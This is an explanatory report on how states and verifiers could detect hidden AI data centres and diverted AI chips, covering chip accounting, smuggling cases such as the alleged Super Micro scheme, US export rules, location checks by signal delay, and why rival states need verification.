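An undersea data centre would be easiest to find while somebody was building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a data centre would need. Repairs would be frequent. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Verifiers might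 notice construction there too, but the chance is smaller, and they would lose it if the state finished building before they started looking.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre whatever the building looks like. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. Cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have equally flat demand, so the records can only identify candidates. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation or a spy with access to its data, and a data centre with its own power station may not appear in the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a determined state could plausibly power a large site in secret.

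### Chip accounts and public records

A verifier can also start from the number of chips in existence and subtract those it has located. This is more promising for AI than for most technologies because few companies make the necessary parts and equipment. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could count the lithography machines in a factory to estimate the most chips it could have made.

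Epoch AI has attempted this kind of accounting from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then have at most about that many chips, which is five times as many as Colossus had in March 2025. An error of 1 per cent in the total would be enough to hide a cluster the size Colossus was then.

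Chip counts are weakest for China, where a verifier would most want them to be good. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered, despite its importance to American export controls. The newsletter tried two methods: counting every chip China could have obtained, and working backwards from what Chinese models need. Smuggling makes the first method harder. Missing chips are a clue to a hidden site, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) could only estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

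Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, so Epoch searches for data centres separately, using news, permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has found the sites that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a thorough government search should find many more. Krawec's proposed public database would rely on similar sources.

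Epoch has to estimate many of the important details even for the sites it finds. At Omaha, it estimated power from satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, then combined this with regulatory filings and information about the available chips to estimate compute. A mistake about the type of chip could make the compute estimate badly wrong even if the power figure was accurate. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. These gaps exist even in the United States, where permits are often public and few owners are trying to hide sites from treaty inspectors.

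### People who know about the site

An undeclared project needs people to install and repair its chips and write its training code, and any of them could report it. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* recommends anonymous channels, legal protection and rewards. Its model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement in 2016 for misusing customers' money, and the three people who exposed it were awarded $83 million in 2018. A state hiding a data centre will not pay a fine that could fund rewards, so other governments would have to fund them and probably offer the informants somewhere to live.

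The chance that someone reports an undeclared project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 500 people independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. With 50 people, it is 22 per cent. A state can therefore make a report less likely by keeping the staff small and choosing them for loyalty, although a small staff would struggle to keep a large cluster running.

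Employees may want to talk but have no safe way to reach a verifier. Regular interviews would give everyone a private conversation with an inspector, so a whistleblower would not stand out by asking for one. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to introduce, with plenty of precedents, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. A state would also have to let inspectors meet the right people, and the staff of an undeclared site would not be on any list. Inspectors could instead ask about well-known AI researchers who have stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation.

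Intelligence agencies can recruit sources and intercept communications without anyone's permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will make technical collection cheap and spread noise and disinformation. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but fabricated documents and images would make open-source searches harder. Other countries may be reluctant to act on secret intelligence because the agency that collected it can rarely share enough for them to check it.

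An agreement can include a way to settle such suspicions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. For AI, a tip or an odd satellite image could lead to an inspection, and the inspectors would not need to know how the requesting state got its information. If a state refused an inspection, others would have good reason to be suspicious, though the refusal would not prove that the site was a data centre.

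### How weak sources add up

None of these sources is dependable alone, but a hidden site has to escape all of them. If the sources are independent and have detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, then

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose satellites, electricity records, chip accounts, insiders and foreign intelligence each have an independent 25 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 76 per cent.

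The sources are unlikely to be fully independent, because a state that hides one kind of evidence well will probably hide the others well too. Suppose half of all undeclared projects are poorly hidden and half are well hidden. Each source has a 45 per cent chance of exposing a poorly hidden project but only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a well-hidden one, so the average is still 25 per cent. Together, the five sources would expose 95 per cent of the poorly hidden projects and 23 per cent of the well-hidden ones. That is 59 per cent overall, compared with 76 per cent if the sources were independent.

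A suspicious rival will assume the project is careful. If the rival starts by putting the chance that the other state is hiding a site at 20 per cent, a year in which all five sources find nothing should lower that only to about 16 per cent. If the sources were independent, the same result would lower it to about 6 per cent.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent", a description to treat with caution because three of the layers share a weakness. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence all depend at least partly on someone who knows the secret revealing it, willingly or not, so a small and loyal staff would weaken all three. Chip accounts complement human sources better because they depend on what happened at the factory, perhaps years before anyone planned the hidden site.

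False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the five sources wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites, together they flag nearly 10 per cent. The verifier should therefore reserve challenge inspections for sites that two unrelated sources have flagged.

### How long a covert project might stay hidden

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that both China's concealment and America's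 enforcement are competent.

Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000, which would need 30 to 420 MW at Colossus's power use per chip. Satellites should find an unconcealed data centre even at the low end of that range, so the estimate implies that concealment works fairly well. The estimate counts only unambiguous evidence, so a project could still be strongly suspected without counting as detected.

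Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped to write the scenario, presents the result more optimistically. In its account, the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly through the size of the data centres and the manufacturers' customer records. A project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly describe about 99 per cent of AI compute as being in large data centres that owners could declare, although they might not do so.

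If a project has to stay hidden for a decade, detection does not have to be quick. A project with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year has only an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years, though at 5 per cent a year the chance rises to 60 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Both calculations also assume that projects still hidden after a year are no better hidden than the others.

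The decade depends on how much the covert project can learn from everyone else. A secret laboratory can copy published algorithms but not chips, so Plan A would deliberately hold back algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. If better methods leaked anyway, the hidden chips would become dangerous sooner. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

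*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites more encouraging IAEA assessments of nuclear safeguards, which put the probability of detection at about 90 per cent. But the IAEA has had decades to develop its methods and has a legal right to inspect, so there is little reason to expect a new AI inspectorate to do as well.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state might use distributed training, which spreads the work across small sites, instead of building a large hidden data centre. Each site holds a copy or a part of the model and works on its own share of the data. The sites exchange updates over the internet, and researchers have found ways to do this much less often than in a normal data centre. Each site could be small enough to pass for an ordinary office.

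The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, found that its own draft treaty was vulnerable to evasion through distributed training. The treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also cover any chips networked for a joint task, so it already forbade distributed training. But MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that an evader could collect thousands of chips in unregistered groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of anything larger.

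MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to distributed training on a scale nobody has yet attempted. It then added a memory limit, under which a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would need registration even if its chips were slow. According to MIRI, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. MIRI published these figures in April 2026 without the full research report, so outsiders could not yet check the simulator.

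Satellites and electricity records would be almost useless against such a network. Sixteen chips would need about 24 kilowatts if they used as much power per chip as Colossus, far less than Koopmanschap and Barten think physical methods can detect. MIRI relies instead on tracking nearly all chips from the start of the agreement, on challenge inspections, and on the technicians who would have to visit tens of thousands of sites.

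Having many sites does make exposure more likely. If each of 20,000 sites has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed is 86 per cent. However, inspectors would find only 16 chips at a single site and would still have to connect it to the others. MIRI acknowledges that an evader could make this difficult by disguising the network traffic. A technician who had visited several sites could connect them more easily, but a state might use a small group of trusted technicians, and the sites' chances of exposure would then no longer be independent.

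MIRI's reply is fairly convincing as long as distributed training of a dangerous model needs both tens of thousands of sites and chips tracked since they left the factory. Better algorithms would reduce the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that low-bandwidth training may eventually work on consumer graphics chips, which their analysis leaves out and which are already in homes all over the world.

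## How the diversion of AI chips is detected

The AI chips in a hidden data centre often come from sales that looked legal at the time. A verifier who tracks chips from the point of sale may notice that some are missing long before anyone finds the building. Tracking also starts with a list of chips and their serial numbers, while a search for unknown sites has no such list.

Chips can be diverted to the wrong place, the wrong user or the wrong use, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the possible checks in the same way. Suppose an American firm sells chips to a company in Malaysia for a data centre there. If the company sends them on to China without a licence, they are in the wrong place. If it keeps them in Malaysia but rents them to a Chinese company that the rules exclude, they have the wrong user. If an approved customer uses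 them to help design a biological weapon, only the use is wrong. Knowing where the chips are would reveal only the first violation.

### Where sellers lose track of a chip

Some customers buy AI chips directly from the designer, usually Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or go through distributors and resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, there are only a few major distributors, and they nearly always sell to resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world.

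Sales records are fairly good as far as the distributor and much worse after that. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know that it intends to divert them. But they must ask questions when a deal looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers must follow the same export rules, but US officials can rarely examine their records without help from the local government.

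The alleged Super Micro scheme, the largest chip-smuggling case US prosecutors have brought, followed this pattern. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, workers assembled many of the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to a buyer in Southeast Asia, identified in court papers as "Company-1". Third-party brokers allegedly forwarded them to China. Until Company-1 took delivery, every party holding the servers was known and had a business relationship with the manufacturer.

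Diversion can also happen earlier, at the factory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 think-tank report, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the manufacturer TSMC. If the allegation is true, no check on Nvidia's customers could have revealed the diversion, because TSMC itself was supplying the wrong user.

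### How many chips reach China

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled vary widely because the people who know the true number have strong reasons to hide it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, enough to fill almost three clusters of 100,000 chips at the low end and 16 at the high end.

CSIS also quotes unnamed analysts who thought that over 1 million Nvidia chips had reached China through grey markets since October 2022, but it gives no range or method for this estimate. Nvidia had deliberately made these chips less powerful, so the figure cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

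Court cases are better documented, but they cover only discovered schemes. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Assuming a round figure of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips, or about a sixth of Epoch's low estimate. The share would be larger if many of them were B200s, which are much faster than H100s.

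At least $510 million worth of hardware allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, just before the United States was due to require licences for chip shipments to Southeast Asia. Business Standard quotes a message in which Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to "speed these up" before the deadline. An exporter could notice such a jump in one customer's orders without any new technology.

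US prosecutors made several smaller arrests in 2025, then charged Liaw and two others in March 2026. One of the others, a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, a filing showed on 9 October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third defendant, a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

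Officials have moved more slowly against Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

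### What the US rules now forbid

Finding a powerful Nvidia chip in China does not prove that it was diverted. The US government agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None of these had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, but a verifier would still have to compare a chip's serial number with the export licences before calling it smuggled.

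On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, released an interim rule on remote access that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if each transaction is reported to BIS monthly, with the product, quantity and parties involved. The United Arab Emirates also has a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

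The other main change covers chips that stay where they are. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

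12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to complete 10²⁵ FLOP and over ten years for 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers renting far too few chips to train a frontier model on those alone, which makes it harder to combine small rentals into a large training run. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a customer who rented from unconnected providers might stay below it at each of them. BIS would learn of this only if the providers compared their records.

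A data centre can also break the rule after delivery by changing its customers. Operators already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule excludes computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

BIS expects suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign, and "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. This makes it risky for a supplier to ignore warning signs, but the information still comes first from the data centre itself.

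The rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over that service. Nvidia says it will implement the rule and has asked Congress to authorise it by statute.

### Keeping accounts of chips

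The basic test for missing chips is the one a warehouse uses for its stock:

expected count = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap

A data centre that begins the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends 3,000 to another site and scraps 200 should have 48,800 left. If inspectors count only 48,300, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 500, about 1 per cent of the total. Small gaps arise in nuclear plants because nobody can measure the material in pipes and tanks perfectly, but chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so an honest operator should be able to explain a gap exactly.

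Each number in the equation needs evidence from someone other than the operator. The manufacturer's sales records can confirm receipts, and the other site can confirm the shipment. An operator can more easily invent scrapped chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 48,800 chips would replace about 220 a year, so a claim of 200 scrapped in a year is plausible, but a claim of 2,000 would be a reason to ask for the broken chips.

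BIS cannot currently do this accounting because it lacks most of the numbers. Its licence and export records show what suppliers shipped but not what each site holds now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One scheme required approved foreign data centres to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the November rule abolished it along with the rest of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The new monthly reports will give some figures for chips received, but none for chips still on site a year later. Malaysia may provide some of the missing data, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

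### How many chips an inspector has to check

Checking every serial number in a large data centre would take a long time, but a random sample is enough to detect that a substantial share of the chips is missing. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the list of chips that should be present and asks to see those chips. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of chips missing and n is the number checked. This is the same formula as for re-running a sample of computations. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the site should have 10,000 chips or a million. The probability is slightly higher at very small sites.

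An operator can lower it by putting dummies in place of the missing chips, because only missing chips without a convincing dummy count towards q.

| Missing chips replaced by convincing dummies | Share of chips an inspector would notice | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 300 |
| Half | 0.5 per cent | 78 per cent | 600 |
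| Nine in ten | 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 3,000 |

If the operator replaces every missing chip with a dummy that the inspector cannot recognise, no number of checks will help. Examining each chip more carefully is usually better than examining more chips. An inspector who switches on each sampled chip and requests an attestation from it can recognise the dummies, and again needs only 300 checks.

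A loss of one per cent also means 100 missing chips at a site with 10,000, and 10,000 at a site with a million. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips with the same 95 per cent probability, an inspector needs about 30 checks at a site with 10,000 chips, 300 at one with 100,000, and 3,000 at one with a million. Inspection rules should therefore state how many missing chips matter, as the IAEA does with kilograms of plutonium.

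### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

According to the indictment, the defendants fooled two sets of inspectors. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes how they allegedly deceived the manufacturer's auditors, who were checking Company-1's compliance with export law. Two of the defendants staged non-working copies of the servers in a rented warehouse because the real ones were already on their way to China. Sun sent photographs and videos of the copies to one of the auditors, who was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for.

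The Vanguard USA reports that prosecutors say Sun and another broker staged thousands of dummies for a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, and used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Surveillance cameras recorded this. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer. Citing the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

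Checking more servers would not have helped if the inspectors judged them by appearance. But if nearly all the real servers were gone, switching on a single server chosen at random would almost certainly have exposed the scheme. Servers in a warehouse are not normally plugged in, which gave the defendants a plausible reason for showing equipment that didn't run. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels, and check the identity of everyone who meets them against a list supplied in advance.

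Inspections also have to be random and at short notice. If an operator knows the date, it can borrow chips from another site and show inspectors the same chips at both. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day, or detect it by comparing serial numbers afterwards.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help show where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random message. The chip signs the message with a key that only it should have and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the landmark server measures how long the reply took.

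Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and the message has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the landmark. It may be closer, because cables take indirect routes and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. A chip 20 kilometres away might take 3 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 300 kilometres. Timing the chip's replies to several landmarks narrows down the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

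The method doesn't need to be very precise when the restricted location is far away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A reply in 5 milliseconds would comfortably rule out Hong Kong. For a chip near a restricted country's border, the landmark would have to be closer and the reply faster.

According to CSIS, critics argue that a state could defeat such checks with proxies or artificial delays. Extra delay can hide where a chip is but can't make a distant chip seem close, so the verifier should treat a slow reply as "location not confirmed" and investigate further. Other forms of evasion are more serious. An exceptionally fast connection might beat a time limit based on ordinary internet traffic, so the verifier should base the limit on the physical speed of signals. The result would also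 be worthless if someone extracted the chip's key or took control of a landmark. Most smugglers probably can't do either, but a state might be able to.

The method doesn't work while chips are in a box, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that it would miss any diversion in transit. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the servers disappeared before anyone at the declared destination had switched them on. A timing check could still have helped if Company-1 had been required to bring the servers online by a fixed date and had missed it.

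A chip's silence is harder to interpret later on, because some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which 50,000 are offline for innocent reasons and 10,000 are silent because they were smuggled. Only one in six silent chips has then been smuggled. That share rises if the verifier waits, because idle chips usually come back into service. The chips that are still silent could be candidates for an inspection.

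Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. Critics told CSIS that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Its replies would take the same time in either case.

### Ten methods that could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US government or industry could introduce in about a year, and rated ten of them. "High" effectiveness means a method is hard to evade for all three types of opponent they considered: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through intermediaries, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get around it, and "low" means a moderately well-resourced one could.

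| Method | Checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Place | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Place | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Place | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Place | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
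| Random requests to return a chip | Place | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Place | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
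| Audits of computing power supplied to cloud customers | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

All three methods rated high concern the chips' location. A company that rents chips through a respectable-looking intermediary would face only methods rated medium or low. Enhanced customer checks trace a buyer's owners and compare them with sanctions lists, but they happen before the sale, so they miss later changes of owner or customer. Comparing a customer's declared use with its business might flag an unusually large order from a small biology laboratory, but not a front company's order that fit its stated business.

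The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, and nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers. The high rating for signal delay looks generous, because their own paper describes ways a capable opponent could manipulate the measurements. On-site inspections deserve their rating only if the inspectors do more than a visual check.

Random return requests are perhaps the most interesting of the ten. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips, which could expose a dummy that looks convincing in a dark rack. Meeting the deadline wouldn't prove that a chip was in the right country, because a courier can cross a border in less than a day. Owners would therefore have to use an established shipping company that records where it collected the parcel.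 Recalling 300 chips a year out of a million would add very little to the roughly 4,500 that owners would replace anyway at the supercomputing centre's rate. But the register does not exist, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

Checking on chips by video costs less than visiting in person, and the IAEA already uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material. But software can now generate fake live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, and by placing each camera in view of another.

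Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, using signal delay continuously, confirming its results from time to time by video, and saving visits for risky exports or unexplained anomalies. They chose this arrangement largely because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall. That sum would have to cover everything BIS does, and it is less than the value of the servers allegedly diverted over a few weeks in 2025.

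They therefore want private auditors accredited by BIS to do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet, and the Super Micro case suggests that one would need strict rules on gifts and independent checks on the auditors.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this one was not yet law when Eastland's report was published.

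The act would leave the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Signal delay is one option, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as others. An attestation can be a company's written assurance, which verifies very little without independent evidence. The act could therefore lead to strict tracking or only to more written assurances.

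In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the committee's version for requiring only "periodic" audits, because a company that can predict an audit can prepare for it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports this criticism. The same version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might have no effect until December 2027. The requirement covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred, but apparently not those already installed abroad.

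On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

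According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the operator installs an open-source program on its servers that reads technical data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia uses this data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software works with three generations of chip but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The evidence is weaker for the H100 and H200, both named in the Super Micro indictment, because they belong to the older Hopper generation.

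Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. It has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Because Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking, its data would be more convincing if BIS or an outside auditor could examine them directly.

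### Objections from industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. But engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia now requires customers to use a tracking product, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call it untested, at least against an opponent trying to cheat.

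Cost is a weak objection to the timing check. CSIS estimates that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, as do Avellar and Grunewald. Even the highest annual figure is 0.5 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The estimates leave out what companies would pay for audits, staff and responses to false alarms. A timing check may need only a software update. If it needed new hardware, the six months allowed by the original bill would be too short, since CSIS warned in 2025 that major changes to a chip take two to three years.

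The security objection deserves more attention because any function that lets a chip respond to outside requests gives attackers a target, and the same flaw could exist in millions of chips. A timing check can be very small, since the chip only has to sign a random number and return it. Fleet Intelligence collects much more data. Customers can inspect its open-source program to see what it sends, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data.

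CSIS also warns that buyers may turn to suppliers whose chips aren't tracked. It cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a US plan from the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted devices. The plan damaged American companies abroad and helped their competitors. China has already accused Nvidia of building location tracking into its chips. Other customers' willingness to leave would depend on whether they could buy comparable chips elsewhere, and for now few other companies sell them.

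Some buyers may welcome tracking if it gets them a licence sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers were having to go through another layer of checks because of the November rule. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval.

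## Why agreements between rivals depend on verification

The United States sets the terms of sale for the chips it exports, so it can track them without China's consent. It has no such power over the chips China makes or the models China trains. To restrict those, it would need a deal in which both countries accept limits, and each would want good evidence that the other was keeping to them.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why rivals can fail to reach deals that would benefit both. War takes so many lives and so much money that two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon finds two main obstacles: states have private information about their strength and intentions, which they have reasons to misrepresent, and they cannot easily commit to a deal, because no higher authority will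 punish a state that breaks its word. The same obstacles affect deals on weapons or AI, where the alternative may be an expensive race instead of a war.

Talking does little to reveal private information. If a state would demand less of a rival that announced it was willing to fight, the rival would announce this whether or not it was true, so the announcement would reveal nothing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim of Japanese strength, and Japan would have made its plans less likely to work by explaining them.

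A country can promise to stop training large AI models whether or not it intends to keep the promise. Letting in inspectors is better evidence of its intentions, because a cheater would worry about what they might find.

### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back or secretly race ahead. The numbers show how much each state values the result, with A's first.

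| | B holds back | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | −20, 40 |
| A races in secret | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 40 by racing and 30 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −20 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 0, although each would have got 30 if both had held back. This happens even if neither state is especially aggressive and each understands the other perfectly.

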